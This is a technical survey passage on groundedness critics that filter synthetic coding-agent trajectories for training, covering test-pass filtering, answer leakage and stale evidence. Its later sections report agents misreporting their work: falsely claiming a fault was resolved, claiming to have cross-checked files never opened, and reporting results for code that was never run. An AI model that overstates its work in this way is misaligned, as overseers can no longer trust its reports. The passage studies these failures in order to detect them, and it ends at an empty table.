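# Groundedness critics for synthetic agent trajectories

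## How agent transcripts are generated and used for training

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository through tools. The model writes reasoning and a command, a program runs the command and returns the output, and the model continues until it submits a change to the code. The full record of a run is called a trajectory. Developers often collect trajectories from a strong model, the teacher, and train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. A groundedness critic filters this training material by checking whether each statement about the repository is supported by the task description or an earlier tool result.

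### A short run

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) introduces P2T, a system for producing such training data, and documents a run on a real bug in moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user had requested the rules of one security group by filtering on its ID, but moto returned the rules of every group. The agent starts from the issue text, which is the user's report of this problem.

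Partway through the run, the agent has reproduced the bug and read the function that handles the request. On line 197, this function gets the filter by calling `_get_param('Filter')`. The agent reasons that before going deeper, it should check how the neighbouring function `describe_security_groups` reads its filters. It makes a tool call to search the same file and finds that the neighbouring function uses a different helper, `_filters_from_querystring()`, on line 186. The agent opens the file that defines this helper, then runs another search and finds that the other handlers use it too. It changes line 197 to match, which fixes the bug.

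In symbols, *d* is the issue text. At turn *t* the agent writes a step *yₜ*, which consists of reasoning and an action, and the tool returns an observation *oₜ*. Everything that came before the step is the visible prefix:

hₜ = (d, y₁, o₁, …, yₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

When the agent decides to look at the neighbouring function, *h* contains the issue, the earlier steps and their outputs. *h* includes that function's call to the other helper only after the next observation.

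### Training by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning cuts each trajectory into pairs of a prefix and the step that followed it. If *D* is the set of all such pairs, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) · Σ log π_θ(y | h), summed over all pairs (h, y) in D

Here π_θ(y | h) is the probability that the student assigns to step *y* after prefix *h*. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote in the same position, which is why the method is also called behavioural cloning. A step is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) notes that trainers normally leave observations out of that sum. The student receives tool outputs as context and learns to predict only the agent's own words and commands.

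The formula does not distinguish a well-supported step from a lucky one. Suppose that in the moto run, before looking anything up, the agent had written that `_get_param` matches keys exactly and that this is why the filter fails. The statement is true, because the function looks for a key named exactly "Filter", the request contains "Filter.1.Name", and the lookup comes back empty. But the agent has not yet opened the function, and nothing in *h* shows how it behaves. *From Patches to Trajectories* gives this exact sentence as an example of what its critic should reject.

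Even if the run goes on to the correct fix, the unsupported sentence enters *D* with the same weight as everything else. If the student at first gives the sentence a probability of 1%, its term in the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. Training can reduce the term to 0.7 by raising the probability to 50%. The term does not depend on whether the final patch works. Because the prefix contains no evidence from which to infer the sentence, the update trains the student to name a cause before looking for one. One such pair among many thousands will change little, but a teacher that does this regularly gives the student a pattern to learn, and in a repository where the guess is wrong, the same habit produces a confident false claim.

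Models evidently learn a good deal from flawed transcripts, presumably including how to use the tools at all, though they also pick up the flaws. Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,000 runs that had all ended in failure. It then solved between 27.7% and 29.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, depending on the training run, up from 7.0% before. *From Patches to Trajectories* therefore goes too far in concluding that a trajectory's training value "is bounded by its weakest step".

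SWE-bench Verified is the usual benchmark in this field. It consists of 500 problems that software engineers selected from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 GitHub issues and their fixes from 12 Python repositories.

### Test-pass filtering

Models are rarely trained on every trajectory a teacher produces. The standard method is to sample one or more trajectories per task, apply the final patch from each, run the task's tests, and keep the trajectories whose patch passes. This is called rejection sampling fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning.

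Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. SWE-Gym contains 2,438 real Python tasks from 11 repositories, each task with a runnable environment and tests. They sampled roughly 6,000 runs and kept the 491 that passed. Training on those raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Pools of passing trajectories have since grown a great deal. *Marathoner* (2026) reports a training set of 40,820 passing trajectories, and *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public corpus in which 155,144 of 258,134 trajectories pass.

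The tests check only the final patch, so two runs that end in the same patch get the same result, however they reached it. Li and colleagues show two passing runs on one task from the pygments library that would both go into the training set. One reaches the fix in 36 steps, while the other takes 73 and is full of interrupted commands and killed processes.

Slinko and colleagues had a language model label individual steps, and it marked 4.1% of the steps in passing runs as harmful, compared with 7.1% in failing runs. The model was a poor labeller. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 58.6% of the time and caught only 28% of the steps they considered harmful, so 4.1% is more likely an undercount than an overcount. The study counted a step as harmful if it departed from the shortest route to a fix, which is a different fault from making a claim without evidence.

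*From Patches to Trajectories* contains an audit of what the filter does to SWE-Gym data under two teachers, with a budget of 100 steps per run:

| | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-5-FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained trajectories that used up the budget without finishing normally | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| File views in retained trajectories that repeated an earlier view | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Tasks that yielded no training data | 70.2% | 64.7% |

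In the runs behind the first row, the agent never declared the task finished, but its code happened to pass the tests when the budget ran out. These figures show that the filter keeps some trajectories in which the agent worked poorly. However, they measure length and repetition, not how often the agent makes unsupported claims in the retained trajectories.

The last row shows a separate problem, which is that a task contributes nothing if the teacher never produces a passing patch. These are mostly the hard tasks, and more sampling recovers few of them. Four passes with the Qwen teacher solved 34.3% of the tasks, up from about 29% for a single pass. Pan and colleagues had already found that repeated sampling biases the data towards easy problems.

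The tests can also reward the wrong run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from the web framework Django whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not specify. GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later release notes. An agent that relied only on the issue and the code would have had almost no way to arrive at that name, so a filter that keeps only passing runs would favor runs that drew on memory.

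It is hard to know how common this is. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, but it had chosen problems that its o3 model often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark is probably lower. SWE-Gym reuses SWE-bench's scripts for extracting tasks, so it probably has some of the same mismatches. OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark is still useful for comparing two student models with the same base model, since both start with whatever that model had memorised.

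Many agent tasks have no test suite, so dataset builders filter trajectories with other checks. *TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 1.5 million trajectories in which agents call real online tools on 495 servers. Its rules drop a trajectory if the agent failed to start or connect, if it made no tool call, if a tool response contains a failure, or if the text includes file paths from the local machine. The pipeline also measures whether the agent used the required tools in the expected order. A language model then rates each trajectory for completeness (whether it fulfilled the request) and conciseness (whether it took the fewest necessary steps). These checks are sensible and typical of such datasets, but none of the rules would catch an invented statement between two successful tool calls, and neither rating covers it.

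### Three ways of making a trajectory

How much a critic has to check depends on where the observations came from and what information the writer of the steps already had.

In the simplest setup, the teacher model has only the information the student will have, and every command is actually run. SWE-Gym and TOUCAN both work this way. The observations are therefore what the tools really returned, and the remaining risk is that the teacher writes something they don't support. Running code for real takes a lot of work and computing, because every repository needs a working installation. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours setting up and validating SWE-Gym's installations, and the resulting environment images take up 6 terabytes.

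A second approach keeps the real tools and also uses a known solution. Each SWE-Gym task comes with the patch that the project's developers wrote, which the ordinary recipe ignores. P2T uses this patch as privileged information, meaning that it helps generate the data but is never shown to the student. A component called the curator may occasionally rewrite a step to steer the run towards a fact the fix depends on.

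In the moto run, for example, the curator replaced one empty thought with the search for the neighbouring function, and the teacher worked out the rest without seeing the patch. When the teacher continued from the same point without this edit, it spent about a hundred further steps in the wrong layer of the code and broke an existing test, so a test-pass filter would have discarded the run. Such edits recover data from tasks the teacher would otherwise fail, but they can also introduce leakage, where a step reflects knowledge that only the hidden patch could have supplied.

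The third approach reduces the need for execution by having a model write tool results as well. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model extends example trajectories into new ones without a real environment. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates only some tool results. File listings, searches and edits run for real, because a model might invent files that do not exist. When the agent runs a program or a test, a model predicts the output, using an input that includes the correct patch, which is hidden from the agent.

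In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write the whole transcript, including tool results, and then replace the simulated file contents with the real ones from the repository. Because they still expected invented content to make the data noisy, they used it for continued pretraining, which they consider more tolerant of errors than fine-tuning.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods by procedure into augmentation of existing trajectories, sequential interaction, tree search and model simulation. For groundedness, the origin of the observations matters more than the procedure, because when a model has written the test output, a step can follow from everything before it in the transcript and still make a false claim about the repository.

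## What it means for a claim to be grounded

A claim is grounded relative to a moment in the run and a body of evidence. For example, the sentence from the moto run about `_get_param` matching keys exactly can be grounded only after the agent has read that function, even though reading it changes neither the sentence nor the repository.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, define this idea exactly for agents that look up and change a user's records. They start with every state the records might be in and keep only those that could have produced the agent's observations. A claim is entailed if it holds in every remaining state, refuted if it holds in none, and open otherwise. Suppose a user asks to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search tool returns only the first match. The claim that just one reservation fits the name is open,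 because the tool would return one record whether one or two exist. The claim would be refuted if the tool reported a total of two matches, and entailed if it returned a complete list with one entry.

The same definition works for trajectories. Let Eₜ be the part of the visible prefix hₜ that counts as evidence, and let σ(Eₜ) be the set of repository states that could have produced it. If *c* stands for the set of states in which the claim is true, then:

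c is grounded at step t if σ(Eₜ) ⊆ c

A critic that applies this rule rejects open claims as well as refuted ones. The moto sentence is open until the agent reads the function, which might match keys exactly or ignore case.

Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because it is always possible that, say, another file replaces the function at run time. Practical critics therefore allow a little inference. The model judge in *From Patches to Trajectories* accepts a claim if the issue states it, an earlier tool output shows it, or it is "trivially derivable" from these. The paper also uses a verifier to decide whether the agent has established a fact, and the verifier's prompt tells it not to count evidence that is merely consistent with the fact. For example, if a search result shows a function's name but not its body, the agent does not yet know what the function does.

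### Truth, success and usefulness

Under the strict rule, a grounded claim is true as long as the tool outputs are correct and nothing has changed since, because the real state is one of those the outputs leave possible. The looser standard, which allows one-step inferences, doesn't guarantee this. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults in software systems, includes a test where an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. These reports were false, but a judge using the looser standard would probably pass them, since a successful write is ordinary evidence that a repair worked.

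A lucky guess has the opposite fault, since it is true but ungrounded. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework for testing agents that answer questions from company records, calls such an answer "state-invalid correct". In one example, an agent uses a document from March 12 to answer a question about what was known on March 5.

Groundedness is also separate from success, since an agent can support every statement it makes and still run out of steps. A grounded step may not be useful either. For example, an agent that rereads a file and describes it correctly is grounded but learns nothing. P2T therefore scores progress separately and multiplies that score by a groundedness value of 0 or 1.

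One also cannot tell from a transcript whether the stated evidence led the model to its answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) proves this by constructing, for any recorded run, two agents that would both produce exactly that run, but only one of which would revise its answer if the evidence changed. An evaluator that reads only the recorded run must give both agents the same score. The paper reserves "grounded" for answers that depend on the evidence, which one can test only by changing the evidence and running the agent again.

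Filtering training data is easier because the filter can ignore whether the teacher's claim came from memory or from the file. A teacher may remember moto's source code but still open the file before describing it. The student still receives a transcript in which the evidence comes before the claim, and it learns to imitate that order.

### Critics that predict success

Many critic or verifier models for coding agents estimate whether a run succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 150,000 pieces of real work, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent finished. A language model labelled each piece for 24 behavioural features, including insufficient testing, repeating failed actions and user frustration. The critic learned to predict these features along with success, which Wang and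 colleagues measured mainly by how much of the agent's code survived into the final merged change. Only 4% of the pieces had that measurement.

The result is useful for choosing between runs. On SWE-bench tasks where the choice could matter, picking the critic's top-ranked attempt out of eight raised the success rate by 15.9 points over picking at random. But the features describe how an agent works, and none of the named ones measures whether a particular statement is supported. "Insufficient analysis" comes closest, but an agent can analyse a lot of code and still invent a detail.

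*SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter model to read a run and predict whether it resolved the issue. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives +1 when its answer agrees with the unit tests and −1 otherwise. Accuracy rose from 57% to 78% over the whole of training, which is 12 points above the 66% that a model would have scored by always answering "yes", since 66% of the test runs had passed. The model also writes an analysis of the run, but the reward depends only on the final answer, and Hu and Chong leave it to future work to check whether the analyses are grounded in evidence. Nothing in this training penalises a lucky guess in a run that ends with the correct fix.

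### Evidence from the issue, the tools and general knowledge

The issue text is good evidence of what the user saw and wants, but weaker evidence about the code, because the user may have guessed the cause wrong. P2T's judge accepts anything the issue states. A more careful critic would accept "the user reports that the filter has no effect" but let a tool result override the user's account of the code.

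Agents do not reliably apply that priority themselves. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the search tool counted two matching records, but 18 agents could see only one. They acted on it in 65% of runs when the user made no claim, and in 78% when the user said there was only one. A different false claim, that a record such as a folder was empty, made 27 agents more careful, and they went ahead in 28% of runs instead of 67%. These were earlier models. When the tool counted a second record, the newest Claude and GPT models always opened it and then never acted.

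Tool outputs are the main source of evidence. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a framework for finding hallucinations in scientific agents' work, extracts claims only from the agent's own reasoning and treats tool results as read-only evidence. But a tool output supports only what it displays. If a file contains a comment that a function is thread-safe, viewing the file shows only that somebody wrote the comment.

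General programming knowledge is harder to classify as grounded or ungrounded. An agent needs it to reason about code. For example, the agent has to know how Python's `get` method works to conclude that a failed dictionary lookup returned `None`. The instructions to P2T's judge do not mention such knowledge, though what counts as "trivially derivable" must depend on it.

A workable rule is that an agent may use general knowledge to draw a conclusion from an observation, but not as a source of facts about the repository. This would exclude what a teacher remembers of moto's source code, which the student may not know and which may come from another version. Knowledge of third-party libraries falls between general knowledge and facts about the repository. Python's dictionaries hardly change, but a library's default settings can differ between releases, so an agent that relies on them should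 check the installed version.

### The agent's own earlier statements

*From Patches to Trajectories* is inconsistent about whether an agent's earlier words count as evidence. In the main text, only observations count as evidence. In the appendix, the entity check also searches the agent's earlier messages, and the judge may accept an assertion because it already appears word for word in the prefix.

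This leniency is probably meant to let an agent rely on the existence of a file it has created, such as `reproduce_bug.py`, even if the tool returned only a success message. But a critic can allow this by counting a successful tool call as evidence, without also counting everything the agent has said.

For example, suppose an agent has seen that line 197 calls `_get_param('Filter')` but has not opened `_get_param`. It then writes three steps, and none of the tool results in between shows how the function works.

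| Step | What the agent writes | If only the issue and tool results count | If earlier statements count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `_get_param` converts keys to lower case. | Rejected | Rejected, if the critic checks this step |
| 2 | Line 197 therefore looks for "filter" and finds nothing. | Rejected | Accepted, because it follows from step 1 and line 197 |
| 3 | Removing the conversion will therefore fix the lookup. | Rejected | Accepted, because it follows from step 2 |

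The first statement is false, and the others depend on it for all their support. A perfect critic would reject it, and the chain would end there. But critics miss errors, and P2T checks groundedness only in steps that the curator has rewritten. The teacher's messages enter the prefix unchecked, where they can support a rewritten step.

Philosophers call a similar mistake bootstrapping. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) identifies the fault as defending a method by citing its own disputed outputs. According to the paper, an agent may rely on its track record if someone has established that record by comparing the agent's conclusions with the facts. By the same reasoning, an earlier statement in a trajectory can serve as shorthand for the tool results behind it, but it adds no support of its own.

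Some agents already record their evidence as well as their conclusions. *LongHarness* (2026), a system for reasoning over very large document collections, stores statements extracted from its sources separately from the agent's current conclusions, and rechecks the conclusions when the evidence changes. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes an agent that stores each conclusion together with the records it cites. According to the paper, a wrong conclusion can still send the agent to the wrong documents.

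Strict entailment carries through any number of steps, but the looser one-step standard does not, so longer chains of inference are less reliable. If each small inference is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a conclusion five inferences away from the evidence is right only 59% of the time. A critic should therefore check the conclusion against the original tool outputs, even when every step looks reasonable.

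### Observed and inferred claims

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), a method for checking reports on the causes of computer system failures, centres on the distinction between what a tool reported and what the model concluded. Such a report might state that a processor's utilisation exceeded 95% at a certain time, which a monitoring tool can show directly. It might add that this probably caused a delay elsewhere, which is the model's inference. An engineer reading the report cannot easily tell the tool's findings from the model's inferences.

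Kamelhar therefore stores each claim with its text, its type and references to its evidence. The types include a direct match with a tool output, negative evidence, inference and domain knowledge, and each has a weight between 0 and 1, with tool matches near the top. A model sorts the claims into grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), where complementary means a compatible alternative view. If W is the total weight of a group and ρ sets the penalty for contradictions, the report's score is:

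S = (W(G) + W(K)) / (W(G) + W(U) + ρ·W(X) + W(K))

The claim types are more useful than the score S. When every claim is grounded, the numerator and denominator of S are equal, so a report made entirely of accepted inferences scores 1. Kamelhar is therefore wrong to state that replacing a grounded observation with a grounded inference always lowers S. A critic of training data would do better to keep the type labels and test each type differently. An observed claim should match a particular output, and an inferred claim should follow from outputs the critic can identify.

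Kamelhar also warns that sentences which mix observation and inference cannot be sorted. The moto sentence mixes the two. The agent could read in the code that `_get_param` matches keys exactly, but it is an inference that this is why the filter fails, and that inference also depends on what the request contains. A critic has to separate the two claims before judging them.

### Guesses and short inferences

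An agent needs to guess in order to investigate, so a critic that rejects every unproven idea would remove useful steps. "Let me check whether `_get_param` matches keys exactly" makes no claim about the function. "It might match keys exactly" means only that the evidence so far does not rule this out. "It probably matches keys exactly" is a stronger claim and needs a reason. P2T's judge rejects this kind of "probably" when the agent has not read the function's body. The critic must also notice if a later step drops the "might" without new evidence.

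A hedged sentence can still assume a fact without support. The curator's step in the moto run proposes looking at the neighbouring function because it "should reveal the standard pattern". P2T's judge passed the step, although the run had not yet established that a standard pattern existed.

P2T allows inferences that are one immediate step from what the agent has seen. If the agent has seen that class B inherits from class A and that A defines a method `save`, it can say that B has a `save` method. It cannot yet say that the two classes save in the same way, because B may define its own version. The limit is vague because nobody has defined how big one step is, so two reviewers could draw it in different places.

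### Claims that something is absent

An agent can support the claim that a function exists by finding it once, but it can support the claim that no such function exists only by looking everywhere the function could be. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) sets out a strict rule for agents in a simulated household. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a place only if it inspected the place, received a complete list of the contents and did not find the object there; not having seen the object elsewhere is not enough.

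If a text search covers every file in a repository and finds nothing, that supports the claim that the exact string is absent, but it does not show that the project lacks the feature, which may exist under another name. The output may also be incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) includes an audit prompt that looks for tools whose output omits how much they searched or whether they cut a list short. In the moto run, the agent's search ended with `head -20`, which keeps only the first 20 lines. That was enough to find the neighbouring function's helper, but if the search had produced more than 20 lines, the output could not have supported a claim that something was missing from the file.

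GroundEval tests absence claims. For a question such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident, its configuration lists the places where the report could be. The answer counts for 30% of the score, and the path the agent took counts for 70%, including whether it searched those places. In one case, the agent answered that a Confluence page did not exist. The page was one of eleven documents in the search space, but the agent never opened it. Two language models still rated the response 0.90 and 0.85.

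The judges had seen only the question and the agent's prose, not the record of its searches. The case shows that a judge needs that record, but it doesn't show how well a judge would do with it. Flynt also found that tools did not help on these questions. Over 39 of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 0.359 with search tools and 0.487 without any tools.

Most repositories don't list the places an agent must search, so a critic has to compare the scope of the claim with the scope of the search. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "cross-checked" 240 files, though it had never opened 219 of them, and it missed three planted defects. In another run, Claude Opus 5 said it had read about 100 files in full and had only searched the other 120 or so for particular patterns. Either kind of review can ground the claim "I found no defects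 in the files I read", but "there are no defects" needs much more evidence.

### Outdated observations

A file can change during a run while an old observation of it stays in the transcript. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what a new reading of the same source would return. In the paper's example, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

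That answer is grounded but false. Neither the agent nor a critic that reads only the transcript has any sign of the change. If the agent had made the edit itself, the edit would be in the prefix and would refute the claim that the threshold is 100. Critics can therefore assume that a file stays the same until the record shows a change, which makes most staleness in a single-agent run detectable.

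A critic also has to determine which observations an edit affects. Liu and colleagues compare line ranges, so a change at the bottom of a file does not invalidate a view of the top. The comparison has to account for shifted line numbers, because adding two lines near the top turns line 197 into line 199 without altering its text. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a simpler rule, in which the agent's editing tool rejects edits to a file that has been modified since the agent last read it.

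Models often fail to notice on their own that information has gone stale. Liu and colleagues gave three models 40 question-answering tasks in which a text file changed just after the model had read it. The models gave the updated correct answer in 15 to 24 of the tasks, compared with all 40 when nothing changed. With a notice that the file had been modified, they did so in 23 to 31. The tasks were designed to make the old text misleading, so these figures do not show how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

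### "Tests pass"

Agents often run one test file and then write that the tests pass. The output supports the narrower claim that those tests passed on the code as it stood then. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) counts 56 claims in which an agent inferred a wider result from a completed step or a limited check, such as concluding from a test with a mock client that the whole system starts correctly.

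The code can also change after the test. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool that links each "tests pass" claim to a fingerprint of the tested code and everything that code imports. A change to any of it makes the claim stale. On five public repositories, checking only the tested module for changes missed between 23% and 68% of the cases in which a claim needed a new test run. The tool also stores the test command, its exit code and, when it can read this from the output, the number of tests that ran. A critic can look for the same details in a trajectory.

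If an agent claims without evidence that its patch works, the claim is ungrounded even if the patch later turns out to be correct. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents submit their work with `verified=false` when something prevented them from running the tests, and scored the agents' reports separately from whether the patch worked.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, contains a claim that would fail this test. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required reports on both development cases, but the file it submitted differed from every version it had run.

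## How hidden answers leak into generated transcripts

A teacher model given only the issue and its tools makes ungrounded claims when it guesses. A teacher that is also given the solution can also make them by drawing on that solution, and these claims are harder to catch because they are usually true. Dataset builders still give teachers the solution, or hints based on it, so that they can include tasks the teacher would otherwise fail.

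### Why dataset builders use the answer

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) uses the term "teacher ceiling" for the limit that arises when a teacher produces no training data for tasks it cannot solve. Even with 64 attempts per problem, its teacher, Qwen3-32B, found no correct solution to about 13% of the hard problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition.

Hints can recover many of the tasks that sampling misses. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) extracts function signatures and dependencies from the correct patch and adds them to the agent's instructions. On coding tasks that the agent had always failed, this raised the success rate from 0% to about 70%. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) uses milder hints. A model compares a failed run with the correct patch and writes a hint of two or three sentences, with instructions not to mention the patch.

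The SWE-Bench++ pipeline then has a model rewrite the agent's reasoning to remove words related to the hint. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026) describes the same kind of rewriting for agents that examine images and text for forgery. The rewriting removes the hint's wording but leaves the actions it caused. If a hint named a function and the agent went straight to its file, the new transcript still shows that step, with a reason that another model made up afterwards.

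### What a student learns from a teacher that knows

Let *a* be the hidden answer. A teacher that has seen it chooses each step from π_T(y | h, a), but the student has only the prefix *h*. With enough data, imitation brings the student to an average over all the answers that could go with that prefix:

π_θ(y | h) = Σₐ P(a | h) · π_T(y | h, a)

Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in any of four files. A teacher without the answer searches for the error message, while a teacher with the answer opens the right file at once. A student that imitates the second teacher learns to open one of the four at random, which is right a quarter of the time, and never sees the search that would have shown which file to open. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a copy of itself with extra information, calls this problem the "imitation gap". According to the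 review, a teacher that knows the answer also stops hesitating, so the student sees fewer doubts and checks.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an extreme case from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Some agents that had received an earlier run as a hint started with that run's last action, such as putting down an object they had not picked up, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens". Of four hint formats, the action-based one usually helped the hinted agents most but produced the worst students.

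Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran a controlled experiment to measure how much showing a model the answer degrades the training data it writes. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, first given only the problem, then given the correct answer as well and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other scored 78.9%. The solutions written with the answer were shorter, but cutting the others to the same length before training barely changed the resulting score.

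Many of the answer-aware solutions revealed the leak by stating the answer early. Lee and colleagues took the 438 that did so in the first fifth of the reasoning and deleted the line where the answer first appeared. Training on the edited solutions gave a score of 88.8%, up from 64.2% before the deletion. A filter could therefore improve training results a lot by finding a few sentences, although the researchers here knew exactly what text to look for.

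Most of the loss came from telling the model to work towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer without that instruction, the loss fell from 16.2 points to about one. A pipeline that must show the answer should therefore not ask the teacher to justify it.

The effect also appeared in code. When the model could see the reference solution, it copied a piece of it early in its reasoning in 13.0% of cases, compared with 1.3% when it could not. All the solutions used for training passed their tests, yet the student trained on the answer-aware set solved 58.8% of a benchmark of short Python problems, while the student trained on the other set solved 68.3%. The problems involved only single functions, so the experiment does not show how large the loss would be for agents, which can open files to confirm a hint. Students do not always learn to leak hidden information. In *Privileged Information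 Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the share of a student's runs that leaked privileged information did not rise during training.

### P2T's graph of prerequisite facts

P2T uses the correct patch without showing it to the teacher. Two other agents, a proposer and a critic, study the patch, repository and tests to work out what a developer would have to learn before the fix made sense. The proposer lists these prerequisites, and the critic removes or corrects entries that break the rules.

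Each entry in the list has a statement, a type and an "unlocker", the action that would reveal the statement. For example, the unlocker for the statement that line 197 of the moto file calls `_get_param('Filter')` is viewing that part of the file. Besides facts, the list includes milestones such as writing a script that reproduces the bug, analysing the cause and planning the fix.

The critic checks that someone could work out each unlocker using only the issue, the repository and the earlier entries. In the moto case, the proposer wrote that the fix was to call `_filters_from_querystring()` on line 197. The critic removed this entry because it restated the patch, and asked for the separate facts that would lead a developer to the fix. In 96% of tasks, the list stopped changing by the third round. A final step links each entry to its prerequisites, which turns the list into a graph.

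*From Patches to Trajectories* reports a median of 18 entries per task over 1,815 tasks. About two thirds are facts an agent could learn by reading files, and another 17% require running something.

The graph leaves out the patch but still contains most of the answer. In one experiment, the Qwen teacher solved 29% of the tasks from the issue alone, 65% when it also had the facts, 84% with the reproduction script added, and 94% with the cause analysis and fix plan as well. A model that sees the whole graph while writing steps could therefore leak nearly as much as one that sees the patch.

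### Blinded continuations and the single edit

P2T builds the trajectory piece by piece. At each point, the teacher writes two ten-step continuations using only the information the student will have, and P2T runs each in its own copy of the repository. The curator may rewrite one step in each continuation to steer it towards a fact that the agent is ready to discover. The teacher then rewrites the steps after the edit, still without the graph. This gives up to four candidates. P2T chooses one, keeps its first five steps and repeats from there.

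Limiting the curator to one edit means that a model that hasn't seen the hidden answer writes most of the trajectory. It also makes the edit's effect easier to judge, because the edited and original trajectories are identical up to that step. The curator sees the next facts in line and their unlockers, but not the patch or the tests. The edited step must also pass a groundedness gate.

Some knowledge can still get through. In the moto run, the curator mentioned a "standard pattern" without support, probably because the fact it was steering towards describes the neighbouring function's helper as "the standard EC2 pattern".

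The hidden answer also influences the curator's choice of action, even when the written reasoning doesn't reveal it. The curator picked the function that mattered from all those the agent could have inspected. This does little harm if a developer without the answer might reasonably have done the same, and comparing a faulty function with its neighbour is a sensible habit for a student to learn. Jumping to an unrelated file would teach a worse habit, however carefully the curator worded the reasoning.

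The answer can also influence the data through selection. P2T scores the candidates against a graph made from the patch, so it favours continuations that went in the right direction, even by luck. With at most four candidates, this effect is probably small.

### The progress score

P2T scores a step by how many new entries in the graph it establishes. Let Uₜ be the set of entries established after step *t*, and let Nₜ be those that step *t* added. An entry is available if it has not been established but all its prerequisites have. If Aₜ₋₁ is the set of entries available just before the step, the score is:

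Progₜ = |Nₜ| / max(|Aₜ₋₁|, 1) if every entry in Nₜ belongs to Aₜ₋₁, and 0 otherwise

A step that establishes one of four available facts scores 0.25. If it also establishes a fact whose prerequisites are missing, it scores 0.

A step that reaches a fact too early scores zero because nothing earlier in the run had pointed the agent there. For example, an agent might edit the faulty line before finding out why it fails. A score that only counted relevant facts would reward such leaps, since they are the fastest way to the fix. P2T would be especially vulnerable because it prefers short candidates. It adds up each candidate's step scores and picks the shortest candidate whose total clears a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does.

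The rule tests only the order of discovery, so it can also penalize an agent that never saw the hidden answer. An agent that opens a long file may see a fact and its prerequisite on the same screen, and the formula gives that step zero even though nothing leaked. P2T's own calculation in the moto example is more lenient. A step that reveals both an available fact and a premature one still receives 0.25 for the available fact. This is fairer to an agent that is simply reading a file, but it also gives partial credit to a step that uses a leaked fact. Because the formula and the example differ, it is unclear which version produced the training data.

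Even under the strict formula, a candidate with a premature fact loses credit only for that step. It can still win on its other steps, and the premature fact counts as established from then on and can make further facts available.

### How often guided trajectories fail an evidence check

P2T keeps the answer from the teacher, whereas *AgentOmnia* (2026), by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes a system that gives the teacher guidance and filters the results. It trains agents on simulated consumer and business applications. The guidance depends on why the teacher usually fails:

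- In DAG tasks, named after directed acyclic graphs, later tool calls depend on the results of earlier ones. The teacher tends to miss details, so it receives the grading criteria and the desired final state.
- Program tasks come from a reference program with branches and loops, and the teacher receives the same kind of guidance.
- Solver tasks require a good or optimal plan under constraints, such as a schedule. The teacher receives advice on how to reason and hints about the solution itself.

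The system tells the teacher not to mention the guidance or skip tool calls that it would otherwise need. A later check rejects a trajectory if any reasoning step depends on something outside the task description, the environment's specifications and the tool results.

| Task type | Passed without guidance | Passed with guidance | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
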